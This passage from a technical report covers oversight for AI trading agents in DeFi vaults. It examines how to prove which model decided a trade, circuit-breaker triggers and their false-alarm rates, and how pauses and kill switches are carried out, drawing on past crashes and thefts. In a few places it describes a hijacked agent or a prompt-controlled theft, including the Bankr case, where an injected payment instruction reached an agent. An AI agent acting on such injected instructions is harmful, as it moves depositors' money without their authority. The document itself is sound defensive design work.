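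The main drawback of confidential computing is a modest loss of speed. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% drop in throughput on H100 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a 1% to 3% drop on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the low figure, though they also published the high one. A single agent may do worse than these averages. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on H200 GPUs is high for short inputs and small batches, because moving data in and out of the GPU then takes a larger share of the total time.

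Depositors have to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, often by inferring secrets from a program's timing or its use of shared parts of the processor. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could place an inexpensive device between its processor and memory and recover secrets, including keys that sign attestations. An attacker could use such a key to falsely attest that a program ran in protected hardware.

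This is a particular concern if the agent's operator owns the server, because the attestation is meant partly to guard against the operator. Renting the machine from a large cloud company makes a physical attack harder, but depositors then have to trust that company too.

### Which decisions each method can serve

| Method | Added delay | Added cost | What depositors have to trust | Suitable decisions |
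|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge or similar proof | About 2 to 7 minutes | About 6 to 28 cents per decision | Cryptography, the checking software and, for now, an off-chain checker | Moving deposits between lending protocols |
| Optimistic scheme | About a week with a rollup-style window | Reruns by challengers and a locked deposit | One attentive, honest challenger with the weights and prompt | Paying the operator's fees, planned changes of strategy |
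| Trusted hardware | Usually seconds or less | 1% to 8% of throughput, or up to 40% if badly configured | The manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the server | Ordinary trades and urgent ones |

At its limit of 20 trades a day, the example agent trades every 72 minutes on average, so it could wait two minutes for a proof. But ether can move by more than 0.5% in two minutes when the market is volatile, and the slippage rule would then reject the trade. An agent trying to save a loan from liquidation has even less time. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and a single block may contain both the price update and the liquidation.

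The contract could also let a trade through immediately and refuse the next one until the proof arrives. A swapped model could then make only one trade before being blocked, although that trade could still lose money. This would work for the example vault but would be expensive for agents that decide more often. Proving every decision in DX Terminal Pro's 3,505 vaults, at 15 decisions an hour per vault and 6.4 cents per proof, would have cost about 81,000 dollars a day, assuming its larger model cost no more to prove than Solberg's.

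An owner can also combine methods, for instance by using trusted hardware for every trade and requiring a cryptographic proof of the largest trade each day. An attacker who broke the hardware still could not forge that proof.

### Genuine outputs from bad inputs

Even a perfect proof that the declared model ran is no evidence that its decision was sound or its input accurate. Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity (the declared program produced the output from the input) from data integrity (the program fetched its data correctly from the stated source). An agent can meet both conditions and still lose money because the source was wrong. If the oracle and the exchange both overprice ether, as in the earlier example, the operator could supply a valid proof for every losing trade.

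Requiring a proof would stop a thief who had only the agent's signing key from sending transactions directly. But a thief who also controlled the prompt could ask the model for a harmful trade and get a valid proof of its answer. The contract would therefore need evidence of where each part of the prompt came from. Even that would not have prevented the Bankr theft of 4 May, because the payment instruction did come from Grok's account.

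## How a circuit breaker detects abnormal conditions

A circuit breaker compares something measurable, such as a price or the number of trades in the past hour, with a stated limit, and stops the agent when the limit is crossed. Because it doesn't depend on how the model decided, it can stop an agent even when the declared model made every losing trade from genuine inputs. The limit is hard to set. If it is too loose, an attacker can take a lot of money without tripping the breaker, and if it is too tight, the breaker keeps stopping the agent on ordinary days.

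### Stock-market halts

US stock exchanges use two kinds of breaker. One halts the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the 7% and 13% halts last 15 minutes and apply only before 3:25 p.m., while a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These halts are rare, although the broker TD Ameritrade lists four days in March 2020 when one occurred.

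The other kind applies to single shares. Exchanges block trades outside a price band, typically 5% or 10% either side of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band blocks a stray trade immediately, and the pause gives traders time to react if the share's value really has changed.

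DeFi cannot copy the market-wide halt because nobody can stop trading on every venue. Vander Vos adds in *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi* that developers usually cannot change an exchange's contracts after deployment, so old versions without a breaker would stay open. Traders' addresses also hide their identities, which makes it hard to punish anyone who evades a halt.

The percentage thresholds used in stock markets do not suit DeFi either. If ether's daily returns have a standard deviation of 3.4%, even a normal distribution would produce a fall of 7% or more about seven times a year. DeFi also trades around the clock, so it has no daily close to measure from. The price bands on single shares apply only during regular trading hours, and *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* warns that extending them overnight would have to account for differences in liquidity.

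The owner of the example vault has an easier job than a stock exchange because only one agent has to stop. However, the market keeps trading while the agent is stopped, so the owner has to choose signals that justify leaving the vault's positions unattended.

### Eight signals and their rules

In the table, P is the current price, R is a reference price, and θ, T and k are limits that the owner chooses.

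| Signal | The breaker trips when | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Price move | abs(P − R) / R > θ | A slow fall, if R follows the price down |
| Oracle disagreement | (highest price − lowest price) / median price > θ | Oracles that copy the same exchange |
| Stale data | Time since the last update > T | Oracles that update only when the price moves |
| Volatility | Standard deviation of recent returns > k × its usual value | News that moves prices without threatening the vault |
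| Thin liquidity | Pool holds less than 39.8 million dollars of each token | Money that leaves the pool just after the check |
| Jump in bad debt | Bad debt now − bad debt ten minutes ago > θ | A wrong collateral price |
| Broken accounting identity | Total shares ≠ sum of depositors' shares | Thefts that leave the identity intact |
| Unusual agent behaviour | Five trades in an hour, or three failed transactions in a row | A hijacked agent that trades at its normal pace |

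The choice of reference price matters as much as the limit. Suppose ether falls 1% a minute for half an hour, losing 26% in total. Its price stays only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so a breaker with a 5% limit around that average never trips. A breaker with a 7% limit measured from the price at the start of the day would trip within eight minutes if the fall began at that price. The vault probably needs both, because a moving reference is better at catching sudden jumps and a fixed one is better at catching long slides.

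*ASAS-BridgeAMM* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these rules in a design for a bridge between blockchains. The bridge uses the median price from several oracles, so one wrong source cannot move the price far if at least two others agree. It rejects prices more than 60 seconds old and halts if the median jumps 50% from the last accepted price. The 50% limit would be far too loose for the example vault. The 60-second rule would reject many ordinary prices from an oracle that publishes only after a set price move or once an hour.

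Measuring volatility can reveal trouble that a price rule misses, such as a price that swings back and forth and ends up where it started. The liquidity limit is the pool size below which the example vault's slippage rule rejects a full-size trade. The slippage rule would block that trade even without the breaker, but the breaker can warn the owner that a full-size sale would fail before the agent needs to make one.

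In *Circuit Breakers Can Break What They Protect*, Klas (2026) recommends watching how fast bad debt grows as well as the total. A jump within minutes looks like an attack, whereas the same increase over several days looks like a falling market. The bridge described by You et al. instead tracks a health ratio, which is the value of the collateral, after a deduction for risk, divided by the debt. It tightens its limits when the ratio drops below 1.15 and halts below 1.05.

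Agent behaviour is the only signal in the table that comes from the agent itself. Suppose the example agent averages ten trades a day at random times. A rule that trips the breaker at five trades in the same clock hour would trip by chance about 0.65 times a year. If the agent were hijacked and traded as fast as it could, the rule would stop it after 1 million dollars of transactions, compared with the 4 million that the daily limit allows.

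Real agents' trades tend to cluster because the same news can prompt several at once. Failed transactions also cluster, since in a fast market the slippage rule may reject a swap and then each retry. Language models add further variation because, as Algithami notes, their outputs can differ between runs on identical inputs. An unusual trade therefore warrants a closer look but is weak evidence of a hijacking.

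### Exact rules and statistical limits

Unlike the other signals, an accounting identity needs no judgement about how much is too much. If a vault has issued 1,000,000 shares and its depositors' balances add up to 1,000,001, something is wrong. Klas, who built such a system for Kai, a protocol on the blockchain Sui, treats any deviation from an identity as proof of a breach. The invariants that auditors write can serve the same purpose after deployment. A 21st trade in one day would prove that the example vault's limit had failed, even if the trade looked harmless.

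Exact rules are easy to get slightly wrong. A developer might require the tokens in a vault to equal the amount in its records, but on most blockchains anyone can send tokens to a contract without calling it. A stranger could then trip the breaker by donating a fraction of a cent. The rule should require the vault to hold at least as much as its records show. Rounding can also break an exact match, and a faulty monitor can report a breach that never happened.

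An identity also catches only errors that break it. In the Chainflip theft, the serial number on the attacker's transaction was so far out of sequence that an exact check would have caught it, but an attacker who used the next number would have passed that check. A bad trade by the example agent breaks no identity, because the vault correctly records the smaller balance. Only a statistical signal can catch that loss, and every statistical signal needs a limit that ordinary events will sometimes cross.

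### How often ordinary events trip the breaker

A breaker that checks once per Ethereum block makes 7,200 checks a day. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false halts is

7,200 × 0.0001 = 0.72 a day.

If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false halt on any given day is 51%. To get down to one per 100 days, the false-alarm rate per check has to be

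0.01 / 7,200 ≈ 0.0000014, or about 1.4 in a million.

Even one false halt every 100 days may be too many. If there is one real attack a year and the breaker catches 90% of attacks, only about 20% of its halts at that rate respond to real attacks. At 0.72 false halts a day, the share is 0.3%, and people stop taking the halts seriously. Chainflip had not connected its monitor to the staff alert system for a similar reason.

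Owners who assume that returns follow a normal distribution will set the limit far too tight, because extreme market moves are much more common than that distribution predicts. Suppose ether's price change from one block to the next has a standard deviation of 0.04%, which corresponds to the 3.4% a day used above. If returns were normal, a limit at a fall of 0.19%, or 4.7 standard deviations, would cause one false halt per 100 days. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common rough model of heavy-tailed returns, the same limit would cause about 14 false halts a day. The owner would have to raise it to about 2.1%, or 53 standard deviations, to get back to one per 100 days.

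Historical prices are a better basis for the limit than either distribution, but a record of 1,000 days contains only about ten moves of a size that occurs 1.4 times per million checks. If that period had no major crash, the limit will still be too tight.

Successive checks are also correlated. A breaker that looks at the five-minute price change in every block reuses 24 of the 25 block-to-block changes from its previous check, and volatile periods can last for hours, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. If they come ten at a time, 0.72 alarms a day means one burst about every 14 days, which is less disruptive than the simple calculation suggests. But the bursts come when prices are moving most and depositors may most need the agent to act.

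Correlation also makes it less effective to halt only when two signals trip together. If two signals each have a 1 in 10,000 false-alarm rate and are independent, they trip together by chance about once in 38 years. But if the second trips in half of the first's false alarms, because both respond to the same market move, requiring both only cuts false halts from 0.72 to 0.36 a day. Requiring both also makes the breaker more likely to miss an attack. Combining signals works best when they have different causes, such as a price move and a burst of trades by the agent.

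### The crash of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, a US announcement of tariffs on Chinese imports set off a crash in which exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Warning signs that seemed separate appeared together. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes several exchanges simultaneously using auto-deleveraging, an emergency measure that closes profitable positions because the losing side cannot pay. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports about $2.1 billion of liquidations on one of them, Hyperliquid, in the 11 minutes from 21:16 UTC.

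A second, more local failure followed in the price of USDe, a token that Ethena issues and tries to keep at one dollar. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* puts its low at 65 cents on Binance, compared with 99 cents on the on-chain exchanges Curve and Uniswap. AMBCrypto reports falls of about 5% on Bybit and 0.8% on Kraken. CryptoSlate's *$2B stablecoin depeg exposes cracks in crypto’s ‘synthetic dollar’ system* quotes Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly, who put the dip on Curve at 0.3%.

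In a statement reproduced in Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), Binance said that the wider market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC and that the severe fall in USDe came after 21:36. Binance had an interest in showing that its own problem did not cause the crash, but the timing of Hyperliquid's liquidations is consistent with this order of events.

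Binance had valued USDe using an index that relied too heavily on its own order books, according to MEXC's account of a later Binance review. Transfers on the platform were also failing, and Qureshi argued that trading firms could not move funds in and out, which would have prevented them from buying the cheap USDe and closing the price gap. Binance liquidated customers who had used USDe and two similarly affected tokens as collateral, then paid them about $283 million in compensation.

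Binance's system in effect triggered liquidations using prices from a single source. Qureshi said in The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* that "good liquidation mechanisms don't trigger on flash crashes". But the 15-second wait that stock exchanges use would not have helped, because the abnormal prices lasted about 40 minutes. The system needed to compare its price with prices elsewhere.

Suppose the example vault had held USDe, with a breaker that paused the agent if the token fell below 95 cents on Binance. The breaker probably would not have tripped until about 15 minutes after the market's steepest fall, which was too late for the crash. The pause would also have been unnecessary for a vault that traded on Curve, where the agent could still have sold USDe for close to a dollar.

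The pause would have helped in one case, if the vault had also taken its reference price from Binance, because the slippage rule would then have checked trades against 65 cents. At that price, a 200,000-dollar sale would have been about 308,000 USDe, which was worth about 307,000 dollars on Curve. The contract would have accepted as little as 199,000 dollars for it, so a sandwich attacker could have taken up to about 108,000 dollars from a single trade.

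A median would have solved both problems. The lows on Binance, Bybit, Kraken and Curve were roughly 65, 95, 99.2 and 99.7 cents, which have a median of about 97 cents, so a 95-cent trigger on the median would not have tripped. The true median may never have fallen even that far, since the lows probably did not all come at the same moment. The disagreement rule would have tripped, because the highest and lowest prices were about 36% apart. The sensible response would have been to ignore Binance's price and keep trading on the others.

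A median of oracle prices helps only if the oracles' sources are independent. Delphi Digital's *oct 10 crypto massacre binance edition* notes that many trading desks and on-chain exchanges relied on reference prices that became unreliable during the crash. Three oracles that all take their prices from Binance would have reported 65 cents, giving a median of 65 cents.

Binance responded by adding the tokens' redemption prices to its index and setting a soft minimum price for USDe, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*. These changes would help in a repeat of October 2025, but a minimum price can hide a real loss. In March 2023, USDC fell to 87 cents after its issuer, Circle, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were at the failed Silicon Valley Bank. *A Risk Mitigation Model of Monetary Ecosystem with Stablecoins*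 (2025) describes the stablecoin DAI falling to about 90 cents because USDC made up over half of its collateral. A breaker with USDC's price fixed at a dollar would have missed USDC's fall, whereas one that used a median of market prices should have tripped.

### Where the check runs

Vander Vos, who works for Circle, proposes building the breaker into the token's own contract and describes three ways to run the check. Phylax Systems, a security company, has developed a fourth, in which whoever assembles the block tests each transaction against rules called assertions.

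| Where the check runs | Delay | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the contract, on every transfer | None | Every transfer pays for a price lookup | Anything that happens between transfers |
| In the contract, at intervals | Up to one interval, or longer if nobody calls the contract | Users share the cost of occasional lookups | Sharp moves between checks |
| In an outside monitor | Usually at least one block | Servers, data and staff | An attack that finishes in one transaction |
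| In the block builder, before execution | About 50 milliseconds per block in a benchmark | Fees to the builders | Harm that no assertion describes, and blocks from builders that do not take part |

A circuit breaker that checks every transfer cannot both revert a transfer and stay tripped, because the revert also erases the record that the breaker tripped. If the contract reverts, it therefore blocks transfers only while the oracle keeps reporting an abnormal price. To keep the breaker tripped, the contract has to end the transaction normally without moving the tokens, and other contracts may mistake that for a successful transfer.

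Vander Vos's claim that nobody can bypass a breaker inside the token is true of transfers of that token but not of trading in general, because people can still trade derivatives and other tokens that represent a claim on it. The design also cannot cover ether, which is part of Ethereum itself and has no token contract to modify.

Checking every transaction costs little for an agent's vault. The example agent makes at most 20 trades a day, so the smart account can query two oracles for each one. These checks would stop the agent from trading on a bad price, but they would not detect a lending protocol failing while the agent was idle.

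Checking at intervals only partly closes this gap because a contract cannot run until a transaction calls it. An hourly check therefore runs on the first transaction after the hour has passed. A contract can instead check after a set number of trades or a set trading volume, so that it checks more often in busy markets, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stop just short of it.

An outside monitor can watch continuously and run calculations that would be too expensive on-chain. Klas's system keeps a copy of Kai's entire state in memory and runs all its checks each time Sui publishes an update, about every 250 milliseconds. If a check fails, it automatically submits a pause. On Ethereum, a monitor that reads completed blocks can get a pause into the next block at the earliest, which normally takes at least 12 seconds. Such a monitor can stop a theft that takes several transactions,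 but not one completed in a single transaction. It is also another system that an attacker can disable or deceive.

Checking before execution avoids that delay. *Credible Blocks*, Phylax's proposal, describes a procedure in which the builder assembles a block, runs the assertions for each contract the transactions touch, removes any transaction that breaks one, and recalculates everything after it. A builder that lets a violation through can lose a deposit. In January 2026, Linea, a blockchain that settles on Ethereum, added Phylax's system to its sequencer, the computer that orders its transactions.

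This approach blocks exactly what the assertion forbids, but the assertion can be wrong. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) credits the approach with "zero false positives by construction", which is true only relative to the assertion as written. The paper's example is an assertion that a healthy account cannot become open to liquidation in a single transaction. An oracle update that reports a real fall in the price of collateral can cause this. If the developer forgot to exempt such updates, the builder would reject accurate prices in the middle of a crash.

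Assertions work better for exact limits, such as the example vault's rule about recipients, than for judgements about abnormal markets. On a chain with many competing builders, an attacker may be able to send a transaction that violates an assertion to a builder that does not enforce it.

### Testing a trigger before relying on it

Klas's team tests circuit breakers by injecting faults, because developers cannot wait for a real theft to find out whether a breaker works. The team adds backdoors to throwaway copies of the real contracts on a private network, such as a function that creates shares without any assets behind them or one that understates a debt. The monitor then has to detect the problem, and its pause has to block the malicious action. Because the test covers every step from detection to pause, it can also reveal practical failures, such as the contract rejecting the pause transaction.

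If the monitor catches all of 50 injected faults, drawn independently from the same population, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on its miss rate for faults of that kind. The bound does not apply to kinds of fault that were not injected.

The owner can measure false alarms by running the monitor in shadow mode, where it watches the live system and records when it would have paused, but submits nothing. By the same rule of three, the owner needs about 300 days without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100 days. A shorter trial can still reveal a badly chosen limit, and the owner can add past crashes by replaying recorded prices. A replay of 10 October 2025 would need prices from several exchanges, because Binance prices alone would make the fall in USDe look genuine.

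Published detection rates are scarce and come mostly from simulations. You et al. tested their breaker in normal operation and nine other scenarios, and it tripped in seven of those nine. It did not trip during a gradual 25% fall or a sandwich attack, although a separate slippage limit blocked the sandwich attack. Six of the seven successes involved a price change of at least 50%, which is the breaker's limit, so they show that the code follows its rule but provide little evidence about subtler attacks.

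In their replay of 547 days of price history, the bridge entered its restricted mode 141 times, about once every four days, and halted four times. They attribute 62 stress periods to price deviations of 50% or more. Bitcoin's market price never moved that far in a day during those months, so these counts must partly reflect disturbances in the simulation.

You et al. also report that no setting with a limit of 50% or higher caused a false alarm. But their simulations drew random price falls between 0% and 50%. If they tested the settings on the same draws, a breaker with a limit of 50% or more had almost no chance of tripping on price, whether or not the limit was a good one.

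In Phylax's speed benchmark, 900 assertions added about 50 milliseconds to the time its builder took to process 1,900 transactions. Of those transactions, 599 broke an assertion, but they were designed to, so the test doesn't measure how many real attacks developers' assertions would catch. Klas gives no detection or false-alarm rates for Kai.

Stock exchanges have a better record to learn from. The operators of the LULD Plan, which sets price bands for single shares, publish a yearly review. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* compares the number of trading pauses and related events with the previous year's, by time of day and type of security. The owner of an agent's vault could keep a similar log of every halt, what triggered it and whether the danger was real. But with one false halt per 100 days and one real attack a year, it would take years to collect enough cases to adjust the limits with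 much confidence.

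## How a pause is carried out and lifted

Once a trigger trips, the contracts must start rejecting transactions. OpenZeppelin's *Pausable* describes the usual mechanism as a true-or-false value that an authorised account can flip, plus a check that blocks functions from running while the value is true. A contract can instead store an expiry time. In the token design by Vander Vos, the contract records a time five minutes ahead and rejects every transfer until then, so nobody has to lift the pause.

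The example vault could use both, with a flag for the agent and an expiry time for the whole vault. This pseudocode treats the vault and its smart account as one contract:

```
agentOn     = true   // whether the agent may trade
pausedUntil = 0      // when the pause on the whole vault ends
nextPauseAt = 0      // when another such pause may begin
```

function pauseAgent():
    require caller is a pauser
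    agentOn = false
    log AgentPaused(caller)

function pauseVault():
    require caller is a pauser
    require now >= nextPauseAt
    agentOn = false
    pausedUntil = now + 5 days
    nextPauseAt = pausedUntil + 15 days
    log VaultPaused(caller, pausedUntil)

function trade(venue, amount):
    require caller is the agent
    require agentOn and now >= pausedUntil
    check the four limits, then carry out the trade

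function withdraw(shares):
    require now >= pausedUntil
    pay the depositor, recalling money from the venues if needed

function reopenVault():
    require caller is the owner
    pausedUntil = now
    nextPauseAt = now
    log VaultReopened(caller)

function restartAgent():
    require caller is the owner
    agentOn = true
    log AgentRestarted(caller)
```

Each "require" line reverts the transaction if its condition is false. Depositors and outside programs can see from the log entries who paused what. The pause on the whole vault ends automatically after five days, but the agent stays off until the owner restarts it.

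OpenZeppelin warns that adding its pause module to a contract does not make any function pausable until the developer adds the guard to that function. If the vault also had a deposit function and its developer forgot the guard there, people could keep depositing into a vault that its owner believed was closed.

Auditors can prove that a guard works. Runtime Verification's *Kontrol Integrated Verification of the Optimism Pausability Mechanism* gives the rule that any attempt to complete a withdrawal on Optimism, a network that settles on Ethereum, must revert after a pause. The matching rule for the vault is that "trade" must revert for every possible input while "agentOn" is false.

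### Three places to pause

| Place | Who controls it | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's authority | The vault's owner and pausers | The agent's trades | Withdrawals, and the vault's existing positions |
| The vault | The vault's owner and pausers | The agent's trades, deposits and withdrawals | Loans, interest and liquidations at the venues |
| A venue or token | Its developers, a council or its voters | Some or all calls to the venue, or transfers of the token, for everybody | The agent's trades in other venues and tokens |

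Pausing the agent is the mildest option, and depositors can still withdraw their money. Pausing the vault makes sense when the fault may be in the vault's own contract, since a thief might be able to withdraw money without using the agent. A pause at a venue may trap the vault's money there. For a token that exists on several blockchains, Vander Vos proposes that a contract on one of them send a halt signal to the rest, but the token can still move on each chain until the signal arrives.

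A pause has to block every way the agent's key can move money. Elem and Talmon describe how the blockchain Sonic froze an attacker's addresses in November 2025. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker signed approvals that let another address collect the tokens, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. An agent may also have signed approvals before the pause, so the owner should revoke those too.

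### Knight Capital and the kill switch

Trading firms have long used programs that trade too fast for people to supervise. Under European rules on algorithmic trading, Article 12, *Kill functionality*, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm sent each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls this ability essential to risk management in its guidance *Kill functionality* (2017). The owner of several agents can get a similar result by giving each one its own key and flag.

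The broker Knight Capital is the standard example of what happens without a kill switch. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how, in July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders. The eighth still had old code that no longer tracked when it had filled an order. On 1 August, that code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions, and lost more than $460 million.

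Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have tripped almost immediately. Knight had automatic stops for some strategies at one of its trading desks, but no procedure for halting the router.

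Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there as well and increased the losses. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It is safer to pause an agent before editing its prompt or restarting its model, though its operator faces the same temptation to attempt these repairs while it keeps trading.

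Stopping the operator's server from signing does not fully stop the agent, even if nobody has stolen the key. The network can still execute any transactions that the agent has already signed and that are waiting to be included in a block. The pause flag in the contract blocks these transactions because the contract checks the flag when a transaction runs, not when the agent signs it.

### Scope and authority

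Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by how much they affect (scope) and who can use them (authority). A signer set is a fixed group of keyholders, which can be a single person. A delegated body is a council or committee with limited emergency powers. The third option is a vote, usually by holders of a protocol's token. These are some of their examples:

| Scope | Signer set | Delegated body | Governance vote |
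|---|---|---|---|
| Network | BNB Chain's halt, 2022 | Poly Network's coordination of validators, 2021 | Ethereum's fork after the DAO theft, 2016 |
| Asset | Tether's freezes of its stablecoin | Gnosis bridge board's freeze, 2025 | Yearn's vote to destroy stolen pxETH |
| Protocol | Liqwid's kill switch | Aave's guardians | MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, since withdrawn |
| Module (one feature) | Compound's oracle pauses, 2021 | Aave's pauses of single markets | MakerDAO's pause on exchanging USDC, 2023 |
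| Account | Sonic's freeze, 2025 | StakeWise's recovery of stolen tokens, 2025 | Sui's vote on stolen funds, 2025 |

In the example vault, "pauseAgent" has module scope and "pauseVault" has protocol scope. Revoking one of several agents' keys would have account scope.

Some powers are hard to classify. The exchange Bybit listed the blockchain VeChain as having a hidden ability to freeze funds. VeChain objected that its validators were enforcing a blocklist that its community had voted for. They were describing the same power over accounts but disagreed, in effect, about whether a signer set or a vote controls it. The classification still helps depositors because it separates how disruptive a pause is from how much they must trust whoever can order it.

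A protocol can also give several authorities the power to pause. At Liqwid, a lending protocol, one member of the core team can halt the markets within 5 to 15 minutes if an oracle fails, and a group of guardians can also order a pause if four of them agree.

### What the power to pause costs

To compare designs, Elem and Talmon add up the costs of having an emergency power and the losses it fails to prevent. For a design m and possible incidents h, their formula is

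ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m)).

Pr[h] is the probability of an incident, Time(m) is how long the design takes to contain it, and DamageRate(h) is the loss per minute until then. BlastRate(m) is the one-off disruption to people who had nothing to do with the incident. CentralizationCost(m) is the cost of having to trust someone with the power, even if nobody ever uses it. They estimate these last two as

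CentralizationCost(m) = MarketCap × DiscountRate(m) × (1 − s) and

BlastRate(m) = γ × Scope% × DailyVolume / 1440.

DiscountRate(m) is the share of value a project loses because the power exists, and s measures public sentiment from −1 to 1. Scope% is the share of activity the pause stops. γ is higher for communities that strongly dislike intervention, and 1440 is the number of minutes in a day.

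For the example vault, suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a contract bug that lets a thief take $50,000 a minute. The $10 million in deposits can stand in for MarketCap, and sentiment is neutral (s = 0). The times for the first three designs are round figures based on Elem and Talmon's typical containment times. The discount rates are guesses: 1% for one person with broad powers, 0.4% for a council or an automatic monitor that can only pause, and 0.1% for a vote.

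| Who can pause | Time | Expected theft per year | Centralisation cost per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with broad powers | 30 minutes | $30,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| A council | 75 minutes | $75,000 | $40,000 | $115,000 |
| A vote of depositors | 3 days | $200,000 | $10,000 | $210,000 |
| A monitor that can only pause | 2 minutes | $2,000 | $40,000 | $42,000 |

The table caps losses at the 10 million dollars in the vault. Without that cap, the formula would put the theft during a three-day vote at 216 million dollars. Disruption costs little here. With γ = 1 and 4 million dollars of daily trading, a pause costs about 2,800 dollars, or an expected 56 dollars a year given the 2% chance of an incident.

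However, the formula leaves out false alarms. One every 100 days would add about $10,000 a year to the monitor's total cost. The monitor would still be the cheapest option unless depositors discounted it by more than about 1%. This comparison assumes that the monitor detects the theft, which is far from certain.

The choice between one person and a council is much less clear. Cutting the first discount rate from 1% to 0.8% would make the single person cheaper than the council. Nobody knows these rates to within 0.2 percentage points. Elem and Talmon describe such variables as tools for structured thinking rather than quantities a designer can measure with confidence.

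Their evidence on sentiment does not solve this problem. They ran 271 forum and social-media posts through software that scores words as positive or negative, and got an average of +0.028, which would reduce the centralisation cost by less than 3%. They treat this as support for their formula, but how people talked about interventions does not measure how much value a project lost because somebody could intervene.

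The formula also assigns the same cost to a one-hour pause as to a five-day one. This is a poor assumption for a vault, because its positions go unmanaged for as long as the agent is stopped.

### The response-time budget

The time to contain an attack is the sum of five stages. The monitor in this table follows a fixed rule and holds a key that can only pause:

| Stage | Committee | Automatic monitor |
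|---|---|---|
| Detection | Until somebody notices the alert | Usually one block |
| Decision | Minutes, or longer at night | Under a second |
| Signing | Minutes, while members find their keys and check the transaction | Under a second |
| Inclusion in a block | About 12 seconds on Ethereum, if the next block has room | The same |
| Effect | Immediate, if the pause works | The same |

Lido, a service that stakes ether for its users, tested how quickly its emergency committee could act. According to *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*, the members took slightly under 25 minutes to respond to an alert, gather the signers, agree on what to do and send the transaction. Lido had proposed the drill beforehand, so the committee might take longer to respond to a surprise alert at night, though the report suggests it could act faster in a real emergency.

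The drill's timing started with the alert, but a theft may start much earlier. Elem and Talmon's containment times also run from the first credible alert, so using them in the cost formula leaves out whatever the thief took before anyone noticed. The 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed for six days.

A pause transaction can also fail to be included in a block, or be included without pausing the contract. The monitor's account needs enough ether to pay the network fee, which may be high in a crash, and its key has to be authorised to pause the contract. Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, a newer contract for emergency pauses, checks the target after trying to pause it and reverts if the pause did not take effect, so the committee at least knows that it has to try something else.

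Suppose a hijacked agent in the example vault makes the same purchases of ether as in the earlier example, at a price 10% too high, but makes one in every block. It reaches the daily limit of 20 trades in four minutes, so a committee that takes 25 minutes to act can't prevent any of the 364,000 dollar loss. A monitor that triggers a pause after the fifth trade can still limit the loss to about 91,000 dollars, or 109,000 if a sixth trade goes through before the pause takes effect.

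### Attacks that finish in one transaction

Even the monitor would be too late if the agent could make all 20 trades in one transaction. A blockchain finishes each transaction before starting the next, so a pause can take effect before or after a single-transaction attack, but not during it. Thieves often fund such attacks with flash loans, which they take out and repay within the same transaction.

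To prevent a theft with a pause, defenders have to see the attack while it is waiting to be included in a block and get their own transaction in ahead of it. A pause in a later block does not undo the theft, even if the block containing the theft is not yet final. *DeFiFusion* (2026), which presents a system for detecting price manipulation, therefore uses the wrong deadline when it claims that its predictions are fast enough for an emergency pause because a transaction takes seconds to minutes to become final.

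*Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) proposes a system that detects and disrupts an attack while its transaction is publicly visible and waiting to be added to a block. In tests that included 20 historical attacks, the system took an average of 150 milliseconds to detect an attack and 411 milliseconds to disrupt it. That is fast enough if the transaction is public for a few seconds, but an attacker can keep it hidden by sending it privately to whoever assembles the block.

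Making the attack take longer is a more dependable defence. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (Callens, Meghji and Gorzny, 2024) describes locks that stop anyone from calling a function twice in the same transaction, the same block or a set period. It identifies 16 thefts in 2023, totalling over $136 million, that such locks could have prevented. This judgement was made in hindsight, and more than half of the money came from Curve, which already had a simple lock that a compiler bug had disabled.

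If the example contract allowed only one trade every ten minutes, a hijacked agent could make two more trades in the 25 minutes after its first. The committee could then limit the loss to about 55,000 dollars if the first trade triggered the alarm.

### A key that can only pause

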